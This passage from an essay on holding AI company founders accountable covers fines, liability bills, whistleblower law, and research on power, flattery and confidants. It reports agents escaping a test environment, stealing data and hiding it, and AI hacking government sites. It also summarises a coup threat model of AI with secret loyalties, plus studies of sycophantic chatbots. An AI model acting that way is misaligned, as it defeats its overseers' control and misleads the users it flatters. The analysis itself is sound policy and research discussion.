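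Either sum is tiny for the companies concerned. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every two and a half minutes. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $13 billion that year, took in the same amount every 40 minutes. Even a company just above the $500 million threshold would take in $1 million in under 18 hours. California's legislators had first considered a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but that would have made little difference to Meta. The European maximum for a company of Meta's size would be about $6 billion, and Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be about $800 million.

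The state laws may still cost a company more than the fine. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, directors who knowingly let their company break the law are disloyal to the company. SB 53 turns some safety promises into legal duties, so shareholders would have a stronger case against a board that ignored those promises. However, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and Congress could override the state laws.

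The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Under deadlines agreed in December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

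President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Andy Kim worried about "empty declarations". The accord could help if the auditors publish what they find, because a company that breaks a public promise is at least embarrassed. But it adds little where the founder has the most power. Musk has enough votes to replace every member of any committee of independent directors that SpaceX sets up.

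### Britain's rules for senior bankers

The United Kingdom has had rules aimed at individuals for a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, was meant to remove both excuses. *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (Bank of England, 2020) explains how it works.

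People need a regulator's approval before they take the most senior jobs at a bank, including chief executive and chair. Each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. Someone must be responsible for the bank's culture, for example, and someone for how it handles whistleblowers. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was in charge and ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent it. If not, the regulator can fine them or ban them from the industry.

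This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because the bank has to name who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The original proposal was harsher. Kay (2015), in *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, wrote that the commission had wanted executives to be liable for wrongdoing in their area even if they knew nothing about it, and complained that the government was retreating from this. In the final version, the regulator has to show that the executive failed to take reasonable steps.

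Parliament also created a criminal offence. Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* describes the offence as agreeing to a decision that causes the bank to fail and that falls short of what anyone could reasonably expect of a senior manager. The maximum sentence is seven years, but there is no known prosecution.

Bankers generally say that the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has changed how they behave. In the Bank of England's survey, about 95% of firms reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, and 94% of senior managers said they had seen positive changes. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports similar answers from 60 senior managers at 25 institutions, but less evidence that more junior staff had changed. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the Bank surveyed fewer than a tenth of the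 firms it regulates.

A bigger weakness than the sample size is that the firms were answering questions from their own regulator, and few would have admitted that their executives were as careless as before. The Bank also could not compare British banks with banks under similar rules elsewhere, because Britain introduced such rules first. It found that banks were cutting executives' pay after bad events but could not tell whether the regime was the reason. Nobody has shown that the regime prevented a bank failure or a scandal.

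Interviews reported on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found little sign that good candidates were refusing senior jobs or demanding "danger money" for accepting the risk, both of which critics had expected. The interviewees complained more about how long regulators took to approve people.

Sources disagree about whether the regime needs more punishments. The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, thinks the regime failed because regulators were reluctant to use their powers (*TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR*, 2023). *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends. That may be true of bankers who worry about their reputations, but it is probably less true of a founder who enjoys fighting regulators.

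Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was the first person punished under the regime. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank, and he kept his job. In 2023 they fined him again and banned him from senior posts in finance, because he had approved a letter that misled them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the second fine to £1.1 million. Barclays's directors had relied on Staley's account of the relationship, but the regulator could obtain his emails and check his account against them.

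A similar regime for AI would give a regulator the power to remove a founder who controls the votes, which SpaceX's directors lack. It would also require AI companies to be licensed, and American ones aren't. British regulators can decide who runs a bank because nobody may run one without their permission.

### Musk's settlement with the SEC

American regulators sometimes restrict a founder personally. In March 2018 Elizabeth Holmes settled fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. She gave up voting control of Theranos and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. On August 7 that year, Musk posted on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla, his carmaker, private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not discussed the main terms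 with any investor. They settled two days later on milder terms than Holmes's, and Musk continued to run Tesla.

Musk agreed to step down as chair of Tesla's board for at least three years, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla had to add two independent directors and set up a system to pre-approve any of his posts that could affect the share price. Musk admitted no wrongdoing and remained chief executive.

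The requirement that Musk step down as chairman worked as written. Robyn Denholm, an independent director, replaced him that November and stayed on after the three years ended. Compliance was not open to dispute because anyone could see whether Musk was chairman.

The system for approving his posts worked badly. In December 2018 Musk told *60 Minutes* that nobody read his posts before they went out, and added, "I do not respect the SEC." Only posts likely to move the share price needed approval, and in practice he decided which ones those were. In February 2019 he overstated in a post the number of cars Tesla would make that year, and corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt, saying that he had not sought approval for a single post about Tesla since the system began.

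The judge told the two sides to resolve the dispute themselves, and they agreed on a list of subjects that needed approval, including production figures and the company's finances. In May 2020 Musk posted that Tesla's share price was too high, and the shares fell about 10% that day. According to letters that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, the SEC told Tesla that this post and an earlier one had broken the agreement, and that the company had abdicated its duty to enforce it. Tesla replied that the share price post was a personal opinion. The SEC did not go back to court over either post. Musk later asked the courts to release him from the agreement, but they refused, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

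The court order survived every attempt to end it, which no board could have guaranteed for a restriction of its own. But the SEC had left the daily work of restraining Musk to Tesla's lawyers, who worked for him. Paying the $20 million fine did not hurt him much either. He answered "Worth it" when asked about the post that led to the fine, and his fortune was around $20 billion at the time.

### Making AI executives personally liable

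American courts have sentenced founders to long prison terms, including more than 11 years for Elizabeth Holmes and 25 for Sam Bankman-Fried. But the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding Theranos's investors and acquitted her of defrauding the patients who relied on its faulty blood tests. The verdict fits the complaint in Tsetis's article that an AI executive can be held personally responsible for misstating revenue but usually not for endangering the public.

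Tsetis, who used to run a company that made hair-growth supplements, compares AI with that industry. Under American food and drug law, executives can be guilty of a minor crime if they had the authority to prevent a violation, even if they did not know about it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in the 1975 case of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse had rats. Park was fined $250. After the listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, the company's former president pleaded guilty to the same kind of offence and agreed to pay $100,000.

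Tsetis would reserve personal liability for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, under-resource or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He argues that being personally liable made him look for risks that were not on any checklist and ensured that bad news reached him early. His argument is more credible because he invests in Anthropic and xAI, and the rules he wants could cost him money.

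Several bills would hold technology companies more accountable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced one in October 2026, after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked government websites. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make agents' operators and developers liable for hacking in criminal and civil courts. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said that executives could go to jail.

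Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who press ahead with superintelligent AI (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is milder and aimed at companies, and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The main legal difficulty is that most serious crimes require proof of intent, and an agent may hack a system without anyone having intended it. In one incident discussed at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired in September, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and hid what they had done. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws written for human criminals might not fit such cases. He recommended strict liability for developers,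 who would then pay for the damage even if they had not been careless. That would remove the need to prove intent in cases against companies, but few people would want to imprison someone without proof of fault.

Other objections are political. Roll Call reports that most Republicans at the hearing feared new rules would help China catch up. The economist Dean Baker raises a better objection to his own proposal for criminal liability in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (Baker, 2026). He expects that the current Justice Department would use the threat of prosecution to extract payments for the president. Founders who fear prosecution may therefore become more obedient to the president without taking more care to protect the public.

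Making executives liable for what they know can also encourage them not to find out. The "should have known" wording in the Hawley and Murphy bill and Britain's test of reasonable steps are both meant to prevent this. Companies can often pay their executives' legal costs and insure them against damages, so a ban or a prison sentence is harder to pass on to the company than a fine.

Hawley said that he had invited Sam Altman to the hearing and that Altman had declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only five days earlier. A founder can decline to appear unless the committee issues a subpoena.

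### What employees know and what they can do

Employees see the test results, the internal messages and the arguments over whether a model is ready, while regulators mostly rely on what companies write for them. Employees can refuse work they object to, report it or quit, and a company that depends on scarce engineers has to take all three seriously. OpenAI's staff showed this power in 2023 when they threatened to quit, although they used it to bring back Sam Altman, the co-founder the board had fired.

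Refusal by employees can work when many join in. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but the employees had no way to make the change last. Google fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and it dropped the weapons promise in February 2025. A single order during a crisis is harder to refuse. Musk reportedly told SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink's coverage in Ukraine, and they carried out the order.

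SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with any director or officer whom a report accuses. Staley's attempt to identify the author of an anonymous letter shows why employees need these protections.

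The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025), employees who sue under it can win only court orders and legal fees, though they may also have claims under other laws. Illinois will have its own protections and confidential reporting channels from January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU extended its whistleblower rules to the AI Act in August 2026.

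### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job.

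The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. A company should keep some secrets for safety's sake, such as weaknesses in its security. But it also writes the rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator, investigates suspected breaches and decides the punishment.

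SB 53 would probably not have helped them if the dispute was about what they told METR. The law protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. This is a serious omission because states and the White House are both asking companies to rely on outside auditors, who will learn little if employees are afraid to speak to them.

### Leaving in public

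Employees who resign can speak more freely, as Mrinank Sharma did when he left Anthropic in February 2026. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, public attention to the risk surged afterwards. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

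Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the news website Vox revealed the terms in May, Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Publicity from former employees changed the company's conduct within days, but on a matter that was easy for it to fix.

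There is less evidence that resignations change bigger decisions. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If enough left, the companies would find it harder to hire and to claim to be responsible. But a founder who is tired of hearing objections may not mind losing the people who make them. The economist Albert Hirschman also warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

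### When AI can do the work

All these forms of resistance depend on the founder needing the staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need. They were mainly concerned with a small group seizing control of a country, and they included the heads of AI companies among those who might try.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or kept power alone. Leaders need soldiers, officials and engineers, and a plan can fail if enough of them refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do these people's work, leaders no longer have to persuade them.

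Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them alone. They could also build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, so that an army or ministry installs AI that obeys someone else. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems for planning, persuasion or hacking, and use them before anyone else knew what those systems could do.

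The fewer people a founder needs to carry out a harmful plan, the lower the risk that one of them will object. Suppose the plan needs n people, and each has an independent probability p of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. With 50 people and a probability of 5% each, that chance is about 8%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only three people, it rises to about 86%. Real employees influence one another, so the exact figures mean little.

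The same reasoning applies to abuses much smaller than a coup. Reuters learned about the Starlink order from three people familiar with it. If software had carried out the order, there might have been nobody to tell reporters and no engineer to object.

AI could also be a better check on founders than people are. A system can be trained to refuse illegal orders, it doesn't depend on a salary, and its records are easier to search than an employee's memory. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in such refusals, publish the rules their systems follow and let outsiders test for hidden loyalties. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, so the protection depends on other people being able to inspect the training and stop it. Founders would also still need chips, electricity, customers and a government that tolerates them, and each gives someone outside the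 company some leverage.

The question may soon be practical. According to 葉's article, Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, said at Hawley's hearing that there was a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. In November his group revised its forecasts and now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. At Anthropic, employees may hold the deciding votes in a dispute between the founders and the trust. If the staff were much smaller, those votes would belong to a few people whom the founders had chosen to keep.

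## Confidants who can contradict a powerful leader

A confidant is someone close to a leader who can contradict them in private, such as a spouse, an old friend or a long-serving adviser. David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, called such a person a "toe-holder". Employees have good reason not to argue with a founder who decides whether they keep their jobs. Founders may need a confidant more as their companies grow, because there is some evidence that power makes people more confident and less willing to take advice.

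### What power does to judgement

Psychologists often study advice-taking with a guessing game. A participant estimates a number, sees somebody else's estimate, and can then revise their own. The result is a score called the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

People who ignore the adviser score 0, and people who adopt the adviser's figure score 1. If the participant and the adviser know about the same amount, averaging their guesses, which scores 0.5, is usually best because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose a university charges $36,000 a year, the participant guesses $30,000 and the adviser guesses $40,000. The guesses are off by $6,000 and $4,000, but their average is off by only $1,000.

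*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments on power that used this game. In the first, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three photographed jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw what they believed were another participant's estimates, which were in fact the right answers. People who remembered having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who remembered lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

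The second experiment asked 126 students to guess university tuition fees and showed them real guesses by other students. The powerful group gave those guesses a weight of 0.19, and the powerless group gave them 0.25. The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the powerless group's by $8,748, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The loss of accuracy due to power appears to be small. If two people's errors are independent and typically the same size, someone who gives the other's advice a weight of w has a typical error of √((1 − w)² + w²) times their original one. That is 0.83 for the powerful group's weight of 0.19, 0.79 for the other group's weight of 0.25 and 0.71 for an equal split. Both groups therefore lost more accuracy by giving advice less than equal weight than the powerful group lost because of its power.

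Because remembering an episode for a few minutes is very different from running a company, See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work, and an average of four colleagues rated how well each participant took advice. A person one standard deviation higher in power scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on taking advice. This link appeared only after adjusting for other factors, such as colleagues' ratings of the person's leadership. The simple correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. Colleagues rated people who took advice as much better leaders, so founders who fear that listening will make them look weak are probably mistaken.

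Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported much larger effects from a similar writing exercise. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs. Those who had written about having power completely ignored advice in 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 25.7% for those who had written about lacking it. Even when the adviser was supposedly among the top 5% of performers, powerful participants ignored the advice 56% of the time, compared with 6.7% for powerless ones.

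Tost and colleagues' explanation was that powerful participants felt competitive towards experts, which made them more confident in their own answers. In a fourth experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power. Those who expected to compete afterwards with an expert adviser ignored the expert in 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. If this explanation is right, a founder may accept advice from a friend that they would reject from an ambitious executive.

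These figures are open to serious doubt. Francesca Gino's employer, Harvard Business School, concluded after an 18-month investigation that she had committed academic misconduct, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). Gino says she is innocent. This paper is not among the four that Harvard wanted retracted. But Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators declare where their data came from, lists Gino as the source of the data for all four experiments, though the site does not check the declarations. The effects are also surprisingly large. In the experiment that used jars of coins, the powerless group's weight on advice was 0.49 higher than the powerful group's, more than five times the gap that See and colleagues found with a similar task. See and colleagues' smaller effect is safer to rely on.

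Even the smaller effect needs an independent replication, and related findings have not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that a large replication project failed to reproduce a well-known result that power makes people worse at seeing another person's viewpoint. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested a claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf and found little or no effect among 603 participants. The writing exercise may also be unreliable, since in the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the exercises did not significantly change how powerful people felt. It is plausible that power makes people less willing to listen to others, but the experiments support this only weakly.

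### Flattery

The advice may also get worse as a leader becomes more powerful. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives, their fellow managers and their directors about flattery and "opinion conformity", meaning voicing agreement with the boss regardless of one's own view. High-status chief executives attracted more of both. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and conformity thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when their company was doing badly.

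Colleagues admitted to giving their chief executive an average of 3.64 compliments in 12 months that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight into strategy, according to Social Science Space. That is only about one every three months, but people probably under-report their own flattery, and a chief executive has many colleagues. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that chief executives who were heavily flattered while their company underperformed were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

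A survey like this cannot prove that flattery caused the stubbornness, because vain executives may both invite compliments and dislike changing their minds. But directors were among the flatterers, so a founder who relies on the board for criticism may not get it. A founder who controls the votes also has less reason to fear dismissal, and can go on enjoying the compliments while the company declines.

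### Hubris syndrome

Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson went further in *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), proposing that holding great power for years can bring on a personality disorder that fades once the power is gone. The 14 symptoms they listed include a messianic manner, contempt for other people's advice, a growing loss of contact with reality, and a belief that one answers only to history or God.

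A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms. At least one must be among the five that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- using the royal "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one
- acting restlessly, recklessly and impulsively
- letting moral conviction override questions of cost and practicality

Most of the other symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson applied the list to American presidents and British prime ministers who had held office since 1908, using biographies and other historical records. They left out leaders whose behaviour another illness might explain. They concluded that five had developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

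Neither man had examined these leaders as patients. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members that it is unethical to offer a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. Hindsight also shapes much of the historical record, since biographers tend to call a gamble reckless if it failed and bold if it succeeded. Chamberlain's faith in his own judgement would look very different if Hitler had kept the promises he made at Munich. Owen was hardly neutral either, since he had opposed Thatcher in Parliament and already written a book criticising Bush and Blair over Iraq. The study did not use independent raters who were unaware of the theory.

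Peter Garrard and colleagues tried a more objective approach in *Linguistic Biomarkers of Hubris Syndrome* (2014) by comparing transcripts of Thatcher, Blair and John Major, a prime minister without the diagnosis. Throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did at any point in his. This fits the diagnosis, but the difference was there from the start, so it is poor evidence that power caused it. Some of the wording did change over time, but three politicians are too few to show why.

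Psychiatry's standard manuals do not recognise hubris syndrome. The list of its symptoms is more useful to a confidant than to a psychiatrist, because a confidant can notice that a founder has begun to talk in the ways it describes without having to decide whether this is an illness.

### How a confidant works

A confidant must have enough access to notice a problem, be candid about it, and be able to withstand the leader's displeasure. The leader then has to listen. A weakness at any stage makes the confidant less effective, even if the other stages are strong. If a friend has a 60% chance of noticing a mistake, an 80% chance of mentioning it and a 40% chance of changing the founder's mind, the friend will correct only about 19% of mistakes.

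Louis Howe, a former newspaper reporter, worked for Franklin Roosevelt from 1912 until his own death in April 1936. He lived with the Roosevelts for years, moved into the White House with them, and still called the president Franklin. Howe's career depended on Roosevelt's, so he was not independent in the ordinary sense, but he had known Roosevelt long before the presidency and had no wish to hold elected office. Eleanor Roosevelt wrote in *This I Remember* (1949) that nobody quite filled the gap he left.

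Ten months after Howe died, Roosevelt surprised even his allies with a plan to add up to six judges to the Supreme Court. The Senate blocked it. Howe's admirers like to think he would have talked Roosevelt out of the plan, and perhaps he would have, but Roosevelt had also just won 46 of the 48 states, which might have made anyone overconfident.

Eleanor Roosevelt could not lose her position for disagreeing with her husband, but he could still ignore her. She travelled around the country inspecting institutions and told him what she found. He taught her to look into the cooking pots rather than trust the printed menu. She wrote that she sometimes "acted as a spur", although he did not always welcome it. In February 1942, although she privately opposed the order, he signed the one that led to the imprisonment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

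Clementine Churchill's letter to her husband Winston on June 27, 1940, shows how a spouse can learn about a leader's behaviour at work. He had been prime minister for less than seven weeks, and France had just surrendered. A "devoted friend" in his circle had told her that colleagues were coming to dislike his sarcastic and overbearing manner. He was reportedly so contemptuous in meetings that people would soon stop suggesting ideas. She wrote that she too had noticed "a deterioration in your manner". She had torn up an earlier version of the letter before sending this one.

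The friend evidently found it easier to tell her than to tell him. This partly answers the objection that a spouse sees little of the office, but staff will only confide in a spouse they know and trust to be discreet. Few engineers at a large technology company have ever spoken to the founder's husband or wife. No reply to the letter survives, so its effect is unknown.

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2014, Indra Nooyi described coming home late one night about 14 years earlier with the news that she was to become president of PepsiCo, the company she later ran. Before she could announce it, her mother sent her out to buy milk. When Nooyi complained, her mother told her to leave her crown in the garage. Nooyi's husband had been home for hours, but her mother had not asked him to go because he was tired, so the story is also about what families expect of women. The rebuke may have kept Nooyi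 modest, but it did not test any of her business decisions.

People remember these stories because the leaders succeeded. Nobody collects the letters that leaders threw away, and bad confidants get less attention as confidants. Chamberlain, for example, relied heavily on Horace Wilson, a civil servant who had an office near his in Downing Street and enthusiastically supported appeasement. A fair test would compare leaders with and without candid confidants, including leaders who failed. But candour leaves few records, which is one reason researchers have studied executives' marriages and children instead.

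### What friends advise when a company is failing

Michael McDonald and James Westphal came closer to such a test in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003). They asked chief executives of large American companies which executives at other companies they turned to for advice, then examined records of the chief executives' own companies' performance and strategy. When a company did badly, its chief executive tended to seek more advice from friends and people with similar backgrounds, and less from acquaintances and people with different backgrounds. Companies whose chief executives did this changed strategy less, and there were signs that their later results suffered.

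This gives reason to doubt that friends will correct a founder. Friends want to be supportive, and people with the same training are likely to share assumptions. The causation could also run the other way, since executives who have already decided not to change may look for people who will agree with them. Even then, the founder gets reassurance when criticism would be most useful. Many technology founders have friends who are also founders, and after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, other founders lobbied for his return.

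McDonald and Westphal studied advice about strategy from friends who were executives. A sister or an old schoolfriend might be worse at judging a merger but quicker to notice that the founder has become cruel. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on friends for business advice than against relying on them to judge character.

A follow-up study, *Getting Them to Think Outside the Circle* (2008) by McDonald, Westphal and Poonam Khanna, suggests that formal governance can improve this informal advice. It found that closer board monitoring and stronger financial incentives led chief executives to consult more people who were not their friends or who had different backgrounds. An executive who expects hard questions from directors has a reason to hear them from somebody else first. Consulting more of these people was associated with better company performance.

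### Having to explain a decision

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this kind of pressure in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that having to justify oneself does not by itself reliably improve thinking. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how the person reached the decision than in the outcome.

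People who have to justify their views tend to adopt the audience's view if they know it, which saves them the trouble of thinking. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial political questions. Those who expected to answer to a stranger whose views they didn't know wrote the most balanced thoughts. Those who knew the stranger's politics shifted their stated opinions towards the stranger's, and those who had already declared a position defended it more rigidly.

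An old friend does badly on the first condition. After 20 years, a founder knows roughly what the friend will say and can prepare an answer, or choose which friend to ask. Confidants also often hear about decisions too late. If a founder's wife first learns of a decision after the company has announced it, the founder will probably just defend it. Directors can also hear too late if management brings them a finished plan, and a founder who chose the directors knows their views too.

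A founder is more likely to see questions from friends and family as legitimate, and they often care more about the founder than about the share price. A confidant could therefore get more out of a conversation by asking, before the decision is final, how the founder reached a view, and by holding back their own opinion at first. However, most of the experiments used students who had to explain themselves to strangers. A founder who has stopped caring what anyone thinks may not feel that pressure.

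### Chairs, coaches and deputies

A company could try to make contradicting the founder part of somebody's job. The chair of the board is the obvious candidate, because the chair has access to the company's information and the standing to ask for a private meeting. But a chair may one day have to lead a vote to dismiss the founder, so a founder who is exhausted or has made a serious mistake may be reluctant to admit it to the chair. A chair who learns something important also usually has to share it with the other directors. If the chair is a close friend of the founder, the chair also has divided loyalties.

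A coach can promise more privacy. Bill Campbell, a former American football coach who had run the software company Intuit, advised Steve Jobs at Apple and Eric Schmidt and Larry Page at Google. He attended Google's management meetings, so he saw how executives treated one another and didn't have to rely only on their accounts. He was already rich and reportedly declined to be paid, so he had little to lose financially by being candid. Most coaches need the fee, and the founder can end the contract at any time. Much of what people know about Campbell comes from *Trillion Dollar Coach* (2019), an affectionate book by Schmidt and two colleagues.

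Erik de Haan and Viktor Nilsson's 2023 review of randomised trials found that coaching at work generally helps. The trials mostly relied on participants' own reports, and few concerned chief executives. None shows that a coach can stop a founder from doing something dangerous. In a 2013 survey by Stanford University and the Miles Group, nearly two-thirds of chief executives said they received no coaching or leadership advice from outside their company.

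Willie Whitelaw played this role in politics as Margaret Thatcher's deputy. He had lost the Conservative leadership to her in 1975 and then served her loyally, with no remaining hope of the top job. Thatcher is supposed to have said, "Every prime minister needs a Willie." He retired through ill health in January 1988, and her colleagues forced her out less than three years later. The poll tax, which did much to bring her down, became government policy while Whitelaw was still her deputy, although his admirers link her fall to his departure.

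These roles work best when the person has little left to gain and can talk to the founder's subordinates. A company can write that access into a job description, but it has to find a person with little left to gain. It also cannot make the founder listen.

### Chatbots as advisers

Research on AI flattery, usually called sycophancy, suggests that a chatbot is not an ideal confidant, even though it has no career to protect and is always available. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models. The models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced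 that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). People who talked with a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated their own intelligence and other qualities more highly. They tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and a chatbot that disagreed with them as biased. If power already makes a founder overconfident, such an adviser would make the problem worse while seeming objective.

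*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at Nvidia's recent share price and predicted what it would be a month later. They then either discussed the question with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, while the group that talked to colleagues became more cautious and made better predictions. The experiment covered only one share over a limited period, and caution would have been a mistake in many other months of Nvidia's history.

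Developers can make chatbots less flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too agreeable, and said the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A founder can also tell a chatbot to attack a plan, which may well turn up objections staff were afraid to raise. But the chatbot normally has only the founder's side. No worried colleague will tell it about the founder's behaviour, as Churchill's friend told Clementine about his, and the founder can end the chat when the answer is unwelcome.

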